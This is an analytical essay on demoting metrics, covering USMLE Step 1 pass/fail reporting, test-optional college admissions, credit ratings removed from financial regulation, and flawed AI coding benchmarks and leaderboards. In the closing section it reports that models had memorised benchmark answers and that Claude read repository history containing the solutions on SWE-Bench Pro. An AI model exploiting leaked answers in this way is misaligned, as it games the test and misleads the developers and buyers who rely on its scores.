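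Directors expected to switch from the Step 1 score to the Step 2 CK score. *Effect of Change in USMLE Step 1 Grading on Orthopaedic Surgery Applicants* surveyed 53 orthopaedic directors before Step 1 became pass/fail. Thirty-six considered the Step 1 score very or extremely important in choosing whom to interview, but only six expected to consider a pass that important. Nineteen already required a Step 2 CK score for an interview, and 43 expected to require one after the change.

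Later surveys suggest that they did switch. In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024), with 1,150 replies, directors choosing whom to interview most often cited a Step 1 pass (90%), the dean's letter (85%) and letters from the specialty (84%). In NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), with 861 replies, the Step 2 CK score came first, cited by 89% of directors, and 76% required graduates of standard American medical schools to have taken the exam before an interview. Of those who required it, 26% also set a target score, so about one programme in five had an explicit cutoff for these applicants. Others may filter by score without a stated minimum.

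Only 18% of directors replied in 2024 and 12.7% in 2026, so differences of a few points between the surveys mean little. NRMP also reworded its questions about exam requirements in 2026. But the directors' forecasts, the later surveys and students' behaviour are all consistent with one another. Radiology Business' *New data show radiology program directors favoring this factor when selecting residents* reported in 2024 that Step 2 CK scores had risen by about 7 points in four years because students were studying harder for the exam. Among radiology applicants from American medical schools, a score of 250 had gone from above average to below average.

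The pressure on students therefore seems to have moved to the next exam. That may still be an improvement if studying clinical knowledge makes better doctors than memorising basic science, but it helps students' well-being much less than the exam's owners might have hoped.

Pass rates are a poor guide to whether students now learn less for Step 1. Students who need only a pass have less reason to study beyond that level, and a few will misjudge it and fail. But USMLE was also reviewing the pass mark at the time and planned to introduce any new one on the same day as pass/fail reporting, so a difference in pass rates before and after that day could reflect either change or both.

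There is less evidence that directors turned to other signals. *Will Residency Program Directors Look at My United States Medical Licensing Examination* cites surveys in which directors expected to give more attention to which medical school an applicant had attended. Students have also wondered whether they now need more published research, a question that *The Impact of United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1* addresses. Neither the surveys nor the students' concern establishes what directors did. A move towards school names would hurt able students at little-known schools, who could once prove themselves with a high Step 1 score.

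### What a missing score reveals

During the pandemic, most American colleges stopped requiring the SAT and ACT, the two national admissions tests. A *test-optional* college lets applicants choose whether to send a score. A *test-blind* or test-free college ignores scores even if applicants send them. BestColleges' *New Study Suggests Elite Colleges Should Reinstate SAT/ACT* counted 84 test-blind colleges in early 2024.

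At a test-optional college, admissions readers can draw conclusions from a missing score. Suppose equal numbers of applicants scored 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500, and their files are otherwise similar. If nobody sent a score, readers would assume the average, 1350, so applicants with 1400 or 1500 would do better to send theirs. Readers would then assume that the remaining applicants averaged 1250, which would give those with 1300 a reason to send theirs too. Only applicants with 1200 would be left, so readers could infer their score even though they hadn't sent it.

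Real applicants do not fully follow this logic, partly because some never took a test and others misjudge how a college will interpret their score. But applicants to 50 major colleges in the autumn 2021 admissions round tended to disclose high scores and withhold low ones, according to *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023). The EduLedger reported on another study in which students whose parents had not been to college were less likely to send scores at nearly every level of school grades.

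Such mistakes can hurt an applicant's chances. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, examined applications to Dartmouth College. High-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds had a 2.9% chance of admission if they withheld their scores and a 10.2% chance if they sent them. Dartmouth judges a score against an applicant's background, so a score below the college average may be impressive from a struggling high school. The applicant sees only the college average and may withhold the score.

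Rothstein, a Berkeley economist who opposes bringing the tests back there, objects that the study leaves out disadvantaged applicants who got in because the optional policy let them withhold low scores. From the study's figures, he estimates that about 40% of high scorers withheld their scores, which lowered their chance of admission by about 4 percentage points, and that about 80% of low scorers withheld theirs, which raised their chance by about 1 point. He infers that there were at least three times as many low scorers as high scorers. If there were 1,000 high scorers and 3,000 low scorers, requiring scores would get 16 more high scorers and 24 fewer low scorers admitted.

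The estimate is fragile. If high scorers lost 7.3 percentage points, the gap between 2.9% and 10.2%, requiring scores would gain them 29 places, more than the 24 lost. The two figures may cover different ranges of scores, and Rothstein had to infer the size of the groups. He asked the Dartmouth researchers for a more precise calculation, but they declined. The optional policy clearly moved places from some disadvantaged applicants to others. A college that cares most about finding exceptional students will judge this differently from one that wants to admit more disadvantaged students overall.

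### Does the score add anything to school grades?

Dartmouth, MIT, Harvard and Yale have brought back test requirements, arguing mainly that scores predict how students will do. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, analysed records from several of the country's most selective private colleges. Among students of the same race, gender and social background, an increase in test scores went with a gain in first-year college grades four times as large as the gain that went with an equal increase in high school grades, with both increases measured in standard deviations. Test scores did not underpredict how well disadvantaged students would do, as they would if the test were biased against them. MIT reached a similar conclusion about its own students, according to UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on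 Admissions Final Report* (2025).

Rothstein thinks much of this predictive power comes from family background. Richer students tend to score higher and find college easier, so the test would predict grades to some extent even if it measured only income. He points to an appendix of the same research by Friedman and colleagues, which predicts grades over the whole of college. Before any adjustment, the test has a weight of 0.17 in the prediction and high school grades have a weight of 0.11. Among students of the same race, gender, family income and high school, the test's weight is 0.10 and the weight of high school grades is 0.15.

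So scores still add information after the fullest adjustment, but they are most useful for comparing applicants from different schools, where the same grade can mean different things. Admissions officers make that comparison constantly. Rothstein replies that a public university could take account of the high school directly, and that using the SAT disguises a preference for advantaged schools as a measure of merit. Friedman responded to this kind of objection when both economists spoke to the University of California's Regents in November 2026. He said that gaps in scores reflect unequal schooling and other disadvantages and "are not biases in the test itself" (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026). Both may be right, since a test can measure preparation accurately and still mostly reward people who had better chances to prepare.

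The evidence on diversity gives moderate support to test-optional policies. Bennett found in 2022 that both more and less selective colleges enrolled more women, low-income students and members of underrepresented minorities after adopting them. *Test-Optional College Admissions*, which used 2018 to 2021 data from the largest American application platform, found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates. But those colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly from lower-income families and families without a college graduate. The gain seems to have come from changes in admissions decisions rather than in the applicant pool.

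### The University of California reconsiders

The University of California went test-blind against the advice of its faculty task force, which warned in 2020 that retention and first-year grades might fall, but neither did. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that average first-year grades have risen since 2021. The university's *Undergraduate admissions policies* reports that a record 93% of students returned for a second year in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley.

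The figures from San Diego are much worse. The UC San Diego report found that the number of new students whose mathematics fell below high-school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, when they made up about one in eight new students. About one in twelve new students did not meet middle-school standards. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the campus's most basic mathematics course had perfect averages in high-school mathematics. The correlation between school mathematics grades and placement results was only about 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

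These students also struggle later. Among those who started in the basic course between 2017 and 2023, 24% got a D or an F or withdrew when they took the first course in the easier calculus sequence, compared with about 15% of those who started in precalculus. University-wide retention can still rise, because students who start in the basic course are a small part of the system and many choose degrees that need little mathematics. Average grades can also rise if professors mark more generously.

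The end of testing cannot by itself explain most of San Diego's increase. Every campus stopped considering scores at the same time, but mathematics departments at the other campuses reported that the number of students unready for precalculus had only doubled or tripled since 2019. San Diego had also doubled its intake from high schools with many disadvantaged pupils, from 894 students in 2021 to about 1,800 in each of the next three years. The pandemic had disrupted those schools most. Precalculus enrolment has also doubled at the University of Southern California, a private, test-optional university.

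Still, scores might have helped San Diego choose better-prepared students from the same schools. Its mathematics department has found for more than two decades that the SAT mathematics score is the best single predictor of where a student should start. The department still uses the score for placement if a student supplies one after admission. The campus report recommended that the university reconsider testing. In the summer of 2026, about 3,000 current and former professors, from a system with roughly 26,000 faculty, signed letters asking the university to bring back the tests.

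The university's admissions board must report by 12 February 2027, and the Regents are due to receive recommendations by June, according to *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions*. The board will have trouble measuring the policy's effect on mathematics because the university began collecting course-level data only in 2020 and has none from before the pandemic.

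### When another number takes over

As in academic hiring, residency directors rely on a number most in the first cut and largely set it aside once they have met the applicants. In the 2026 survey, they cited the Step 2 CK score most often in choosing whom to interview. When they ranked the people they had met, they most often cited interpersonal skills (89%), behaviour in the interview (84%) and feedback from current residents (74%). The Federal Reserve's committee could replace M2 with a wide range of data because it makes one interest-rate decision at a time, but a director with a large pile of applications can't consider that much information for each one.

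Whether a comparable score is available also matters. Step 2 CK came from the same organisation as Step 1, used the same kind of scale and was open to the same students, so directors could switch to it immediately. If the owners had withheld both scores, directors might have relied more on the names of medical schools.

The University of California had no such ready replacement. Readers gave more weight to school grades, which are harder to compare because schools mark differently, and they could also use transcripts and essays. University of California's *Admission Outcomes and Student Performance* (2025) found that school grades had become a better predictor of first-year grades since the university dropped the tests, but San Diego could learn little from those grades about applicants' mathematics. The campus therefore proposed a "Math Index" that uses an applicant's courses, grades and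 high school to predict whether they will need remedial mathematics. The index would partly replace the SAT, but an able student could lose out because earlier students from the same school did badly. The report suggests admitting a small random sample of students without regard to the index, to find out how many good students would be wrongly rejected by using it. Campus rules allow this for up to 2% of those admitted.

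The university is also considering the Smarter Balanced test, which California's public schools already give to 11th-graders for free. Rothstein cites research in which it predicted college performance as well as the SAT did and produced a more diverse group of top scorers. But the Daily Bruin reported in *UC Academic Senate to consider SBAC as potential SAT, ACT alternative* (2026) that a university working group rejected the test in 2021 because making it high-stakes would reproduce the SAT's inequities. One student told the newspaper that he "just breezed through it as quickly as possible". The test's record as a predictor comes from years when pupils had almost nothing to gain from a high score. If admission depended on it, pupils would take it more seriously, and those who could afford coaching would probably buy it.

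## Removing credit ratings from financial regulation

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to D, that a private agency such as Moody's or S&P gives a bond to indicate how likely investors are to lose money on it. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "high-yield" or "junk". Many American agencies had written ratings into their rules, so ratings were harder to remove than the SAT, which the University of California could drop with one vote of its governing board. The Federal Reserve alone found 46 references to ratings in its regulations, according to CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

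### How a rating became a threshold

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began designating agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes (Soroushian, 2016, *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*). Ratings then helped determine which securities some institutions could hold and how much capital they needed. Capital is the owners' money in a bank or insurer, which absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders do.

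Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, list the charges for life insurers, which still apply to corporate bonds in their account:

| Rating category | Capital needed for a $100 million bond |
|---|---|
| A or better | $0.4 million |
| BBB | $1.3 million |
| BB | $4.6 million |
| B | $10 million |
| CCC | $23 million |
| D | $30 million |

If an agency cut a bond's rating by one step, from BBB− to BB+, an insurer holding the bond needed three and a half times as much capital against it. Many insurers would then want to sell the bond at the same time, which would push its price down further.

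The rules also gave both sides of a sale a reason to want generous ratings. The issuer of a bond usually pays for its rating, so an agency that grades strictly may lose business. Investors would normally object to inflated ratings because they bear the losses, but a bank or insurer that bought a risky bond with a high rating could earn a higher return than on a safe one and still hold very little capital. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, warned that issuers were paying for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

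Soroushian cites a study that isolates the value of this licence. When the SEC designated another agency, DBRS, in 2003, bonds rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than its rivals had and its rating now eased a regulatory requirement, even though the bonds themselves had not changed. Another study found that standards for rating mortgage securities fell between early 2005 and mid-2007. This is consistent with the incentive, though agencies could also have misjudged the housing market in good faith.

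Banks also needed little capital for a security if an AAA-rated insurer had guaranteed it. By the end of 2007, the insurance group AIG had sold $379 billion of such protection, which it said provided "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". From July 2007, the rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities on an unprecedented scale, and then downgraded AIG and other guarantors.

### What section 939A required

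Congress responded in July 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main law on the financial crisis. The section gave each federal agency a year to find every rule that required an assessment of creditworthiness and every reference to ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Firms could still consult ratings, but under many of the new rules they had to justify doing so.

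The SEC replaced one ratings requirement mainly with the judgement of fund boards. Money market funds, which are low-risk funds that lend for short periods, could generally buy only securities with one of the two highest short-term ratings. Under a definition the SEC adopted in September 2015, a fund's board instead determines whether a security "presents minimal credit risks".

Bank regulators replaced another rule with a formula. Mortgage securities and similar products divide a pool of loans into slices, and the lowest slice takes the first losses. The capital a bank needed for a slice used to depend on the slice's rating. It now depends on the type of loans in the pool, the share at least 90 days behind on payments, and the position of the slice. Soroushian points out that this formula is backward-looking. If a town's main employer closes, the capital requirement for securities backed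 by local mortgages will not rise until borrowers have missed payments.

Regulators also replaced some credit ratings with other organisations' measures. Banks now use the OECD's country risk classifications for loans to foreign governments. The OECD warns that these classifications are not ratings of governments and should not be compared with the agencies' ratings. They are an awkward substitute because they were designed to measure something else.

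The work took much longer than a year. In June 2023 the SEC was still replacing references to ratings in its rules against market manipulation, according to a statement by Commissioner Lizarraga (2023). The agencies' business model changed less. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* reports that the SEC studied alternatives but took no action on them after 2013.

### International principles and slow progress

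The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) asked countries to remove credit ratings from laws and standards wherever possible, but only once they had a safe alternative. Banks and investors were to make their own assessments and could use ratings as an input, but not "mechanistically". The FSB therefore wanted ratings to become advisory in private decisions as well as official ones.

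A review by the FSB (2014) found uneven progress. The United States had gone furthest, and the European Union planned to delete all references to ratings from its regulations by 2020 if it could find alternatives. Few countries had proposed alternatives, and some were waiting for international bodies to do so. The FSB also warned against adopting a small number of substitutes, such as the market price of insurance against default, because everyone might then sell at the same signal, as they had with ratings.

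### American insurers and their mortgage securities

The best evidence on what happens after a regulator replaces ratings comes from American insurance. States regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), so section 939A did not bind them, but they had already acted by the time it passed. Under the ratings-based rules, the wave of downgrades would have quadrupled the capital insurers needed for mortgage securities between 2008 and 2009.

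The NAIC stopped using ratings for residential mortgage securities without government backing at the end of 2009, and for commercial ones a year later. Instead, it paid two asset managers, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate the loss on each security. It kept ratings for corporate bonds and most other debt, which gave Becker and his co-authors a natural experiment.

The new capital charge depends on two prices for each $100 of face value. The "intrinsic price" is $100 minus the expected loss. The book price is the value of the security in the insurer's accounts. As a share of the book price, the charge is roughly:

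charge ≈ (book price − intrinsic price) ÷ book price

In an example from the paper, an insurer holds a security at a book price of $60. The expected loss is $43 and the intrinsic price is $57, so the book price is $3, or 5%, too high. Regulators sort these percentages into six bands, and a life insurer's charge for the band containing 5% is 4.6% of the book price, or $2.76. Under the old system, a CCC rating would have led to a charge of 23%, or $13.80.

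Now suppose the insurer marks the security down to $57. The gap disappears and the charge drops to the minimum of 0.4%, or about 23 cents. If the loss turns out to be $50 instead of $43, the insurer loses another $7 and has almost no capital set aside for it. Capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected, but the new formula mostly covered expected losses.

Becker and colleagues estimate that by 2010 the reform had reduced required capital by more than $18 billion. Ellul, in *Paper Spotlight*, cites a study by Hanley and Nikolova that put the saving at $17.6 billion. By 2015 the capital requirement for mortgage securities was about 92% lower than it would have been under ratings. The table shows the share of insurers' holdings that the agencies rated high-yield.

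| Holdings | 2005–2008 average | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities | 2.6% | 22% | 34% |
| Other bonds | about 5% | about 5% | about 5% |

Downgrades caused most of the jump to 22%. Some of the later rise could be mechanical too, if borrowers repaid the safest securities first. But insurers also changed what they sold. Before the reform, they tended to sell mortgage securities when a downgrade raised the capital requirement. Afterwards, this tendency became much weaker for mortgage securities but not for other bonds.

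A regression discontinuity test supports the view that capital requirements drove these choices. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a mortgage security when it fell just inside a band with a higher capital charge. Insurers also bought a larger share of new high-yield mortgage securities after the reform, but so few were issued that this added only modestly to insurers' overall risk.

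The study is strong evidence that insurers take more risk when a capital requirement nearly disappears. It is much weaker evidence that ratings were the better measure, because the NAIC replaced the ratings and at the same time set the new charges so low that little cushion remained. Becker and colleagues note that ratings also reflect expected losses, so the new estimates were not radically different information. The NAIC could have used the same estimates and added a margin for bad years.

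The relief may have helped in 2009, when forced sales could have pushed prices down and hurt other insurers. But that would justify only temporary relief for securities that insurers already owned. The NAIC made the relief permanent and extended it to new ones. Retirement Income Journal reports that private-equity firms that bought life insurers after the crisis later exploited the relief.

Modelled capital charges can also be stricter than those based on ratings. Recent proposals would apply them to insurers' holdings of collateralised loan obligations, which bundle loans to companies. Structured Credit Investor's *Risk-based capital modernisation a catalyst for insurance CLO allocations* cites a research forecast that one version would lower the requirements for the safest slices and stifle insurers' demand for some of the riskier ones.

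### The Basel rule: judgement in one direction

Banks in many countries still use ratings, but with a restriction on their own judgement. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, assigns each loan a risk weight. A bank multiplies the loan by the weight and must hold capital equal to a percentage of the result. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in force since January 2023, gives these weights for loans to companies in countries that allow ratings:

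| Rating | AAA to AA− | A+ to A− | BBB+ to BBB− | BB+ to BB− | Below BB− | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 150% | 100% |

The bank must also examine the borrower. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must move the loan up at least one risk-weight category, but the weight stays the same if it finds less risk.

Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company with an A rating, and has to hold capital of 8% of its risk-weighted loans. The rating gives the loan a risk weight of 50%, so the bank needs €10 million × 50% × 8% = €400,000 of capital. If its analysts decide the company is closer to BBB, the weight rises to 75% and the requirement to €600,000. If they decide the company deserves AA, the requirement is still €400,000, although an actual AA rating would have cut it to €160,000.

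The rating therefore has a status between deciding and advising, because the bank can override it only by raising the risk weight. This protects against banks calling their loans safer than they are. It also gives the bank a reason not to look very hard, since an unwelcome finding would require it to hold €200,000 more capital. The rule depends on supervisors to check the bank's analysis and act if it is inadequate. They could test whether the rule works by counting how often banks raise a weight and checking whether they do so before the agencies downgrade the borrower.

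In countries that do not allow credit ratings in regulation, the Basel standard lets a bank use its own judgement to lower its capital requirement. The usual risk weight for a large company is 100%, but a bank may use 65% if it judges the company to be investment grade and the company or its parent has securities on a recognised exchange. The listing condition is easy to check, but the bank decides whether the company is investment grade.

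This approach is also much less precise. For the same €10 million loan to a listed investment-grade company, a bank would need €520,000 of capital whether the company barely qualified or was one of the safest borrowers in the world. With ratings, the bank would need €600,000 for a BBB company and €160,000 for an AA company. American regulators went further and put all corporate bonds in a single category, according to Soroushian, who warns that banks then get no capital benefit from choosing safer bonds.

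### The cost of supervising judgement

A supervisor can check a bond's rating in seconds, but checking a bank's own judgement of the bond requires reading the credit file. If a bank holds 2,000 bonds and an examiner needs three hours for each, a full review takes 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. Examiners can review a sample instead, but the bank knows more about its borrowers than they do, and it can hold less capital whenever it persuades them that a bond is safe. Regulators who use compute thresholds for AI models face a similar problem.

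Definitions do not help much with close cases. Soroushian gives the example of American credit unions, whose regulator distinguishes borrowers with an "adequate capacity" to repay from those with a "very strong capacity". Two honest analysts could easily disagree about which category a borrower belongs in. Results also vary when large banks use their own models. The FSB cites Basel Committee studies that found significant variation in banks' capital calculations, only part of which reflected real differences in risk. Small banks and pension funds may not be able to afford such analysis at all.

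After removing credit ratings from their rules, regulators have often returned to a formula. The SEC's 2023 rule uses credit risk models, partly to make evasion and manipulation harder. Insurance regulators made a similar change to assumptions about future interest rates, which matter to life insurers because their policies run for decades. Insurers once chose these assumptions themselves, but from 2017 regulators prescribed a single model for certain policies.

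*Regulator Model-Implied Beliefs* (Chaudhary, 2026) found that this model then influenced what insurers bought. The model predicted that low rates would last longer than most insurers expected, which favoured long-term bonds. At insurers with more of the affected policies, the average duration of bond portfolios, a measure of their sensitivity to interest rates, rose from 6.7 to 7.8 years. Insurers adjusted their portfolios even when the forecast changed only because of how regulators rounded one of the model's numbers. A common formula is easy to supervise, but it can push a whole industry in the same direction, as the FSB feared.

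### Private contracts kept the ratings

Section 939A applied to federal rules, not to private contracts. Many investment funds publish a mandate stating what the manager may buy, and these mandates often refer to ratings. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* found that the share of bond funds whose mandates referred to ratings rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020 in the United States, and from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021 in Europe.

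These figures use a broad definition that counts the phrases "investment grade" and "high yield". Across the whole American sample, only 60% of mandates mentioned an agency, a letter grade or ratings agencies in general. The phrases still had practical effects. Funds that promised investment-grade corporate bonds held 96% of their corporate bond portfolios in them, and a manager who strays from a mandate can face a lawsuit. The increase also appeared within individual funds over time, so new funds do not explain all of it.

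There is little sign, then, that removing ratings from regulation persuaded fund managers to stop using them. Use was already rising before the crisis, and no comparable group of American funds was exempt from the law, so use might have grown even faster without it. But managers clearly did not need the government's endorsement to keep using ratings.

The most convincing reason is that ratings worked tolerably well for the bonds that most of these funds buy. Ratings failed badly on mortgage securities and other complex products, but those of corporate and municipal bonds seem to have tracked risk reasonably well before and after the crisis, according to *The Private Use of Credit Ratings*. Ratings are also free for investors and easy to understand. A saver can check whether a fund holds only investment-grade bonds, but has no simple way to check a promise to buy bonds the manager considers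 safe. Competition for savers may therefore push managers to use ratings more.

Continued private use of ratings is less worrying than the old rules in one respect, because investors can drop an unreliable agency without waiting for a regulator. But much of the danger of sudden selling remains. If a manager's mandate allows only investment-grade bonds, a downgrade to junk can still force a sale, even if no regulation mentions ratings. The FSB's 2014 review could only recommend that authorities encourage firms to reconsider such clauses.

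## Demoting AI benchmarks and leaderboards

AI benchmarks, like the credit ratings in private fund mandates, get most of their influence from people who choose to use them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores or by users' votes. Developers, customers and investors each decide how much a score matters, so nobody can demote a benchmark for everyone.

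### How a score acquires stakes

Developers use benchmark scores to advertise. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, includes a table comparing the two models' results with those of rivals. Buyers also use scores to choose products. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, warned companies that had chosen coding tools by their scores on a faulty test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding.

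According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, developers also often rely on benchmark scores to allocate money and research effort, and may hold back a model because of a score they should not have trusted. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the benchmark's software tasks to a risk level in the company's safety policy.

Several groups can demote a benchmark score for their own purposes. The benchmark's maker can withdraw the benchmark, a developer can stop reporting the score, an outside evaluator can drop it from an index, and a buyer can ignore it. If only one developer stops reporting a score, readers may assume it is low, as they might when an applicant leaves out an SAT score.

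### OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Tests hidden from the model then check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and filtered out the unfair ones.

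On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

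In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In one such task, the description mentions only one of the three bugs that the tests cover.

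OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. This is convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure had added to any model's score.

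If 59.4% of 138 tasks are flawed, that makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, or about 22 failures, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed tasks.

Programmers on Hacker News, a discussion site, had noticed the same puzzle when an earlier Anthropic model reached 93.9%. Mythos 5 may have remembered the solutions or become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do. Some of the flawed tasks may also have been very hard but not impossible. Whatever the explanation, the slow progress that prompted OpenAI's audit did not last. The evidence of exposure still stands, and it makes small differences between high scores hard to interpret. One commenter thought that a model scoring 90% was clearly better than one scoring 40%,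 but that nobody could trust a lead of 93% over 90%. That is a good argument for keeping the score as an advisory metric.

### The replacement also fails

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reported that developers were moving to the new test, and CAIS switched its own dashboard to it. Anthropic switched only partly. R&D World's table has scores on both tests for Anthropic's models, but no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

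The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One could be passed only if the program wrongly treated 3 as being in the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, after the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and did not name another test.

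Pro may therefore have been more faulty than Verified. The comparison is uncertain, since OpenAI audited only the harder quarter of Verified. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro and Mythos 5 80.3%. But the LessWrong post had criticised Pro while OpenAI was still recommending it, so this interest is not a good reason to dismiss OpenAI's findings.

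Pro also let models copy the correct solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the files given to each model included the project's full history, which contained the solution, and that Claude had been reading it. The finding came from Datacurve, which makes a competing test called DeepSWE. In mid-June the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Although neither product had changed, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Artificial Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE too, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other tests.

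In February, OpenAI replaced one score with a closely related one in the same announcement, much as American residency directors moved from the Step 1 score to Step 2 CK. Its retraction in July came closer to a demotion because the company named no replacement. OpenAI went further than demotion for its own models when it stopped publishing their Verified scores, since buyers cannot consult a score that nobody reports.

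### Closing, labelling, repairing and combining

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. Developers can still publish scores on the same benchmarks, and anyone can build another ranking from those scores. Aalborg University similarly set out to build its own publication indicator after Denmark closed the national one.

The research group Epoch AI has come closer to making a score advisory. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still displays the results, and the group still runs the test. The page also repeats Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, although OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. It is unclear whether the label has changed how anyone uses the scores.

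Benchmarks can also be repaired. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor suggests publishing small corrected versions, as programmers do with software. He proposed a version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, that would fix known faults and change nothing else. A version 2.1 was in use by June 2026. Repair keeps scores roughly comparable over time, but it can't undo a model's training on the answers.

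A composite index spreads the weight over several tests. The main index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A developer that gains 10 points on a test with a 10% weight raises its total by only 1 point, so developers have less reason to train for any one test.

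The result is still one number, and it can hide differences that matter to a buyer. If a model scores 80 for coding and 40 in each of the other three categories, its overall score is 50, the same as a model that scores 50 in all four. A company that wants a programming assistant should probably choose the first. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate scores of its coding index, which helps readers who look past the overall score. But California's school dashboard also had separate ratings, and officials still combined them into one verdict.

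The firm that runs an index chooses its tests and how much each one counts. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes an earlier version that averaged ten benchmarks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights to favour tasks in which models act on their own. Frequent changes make the index harder to game, but scores may then rise from one version to the next even if the models have not improved.

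### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, uses votes instead of fixed questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then, ignoring ties,

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

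A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

Singh and colleagues analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only their chosen version's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had ten. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

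The operators, then called LMArena, also criticised Meta, saying it should have made clearer that the model it entered was customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

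LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error.

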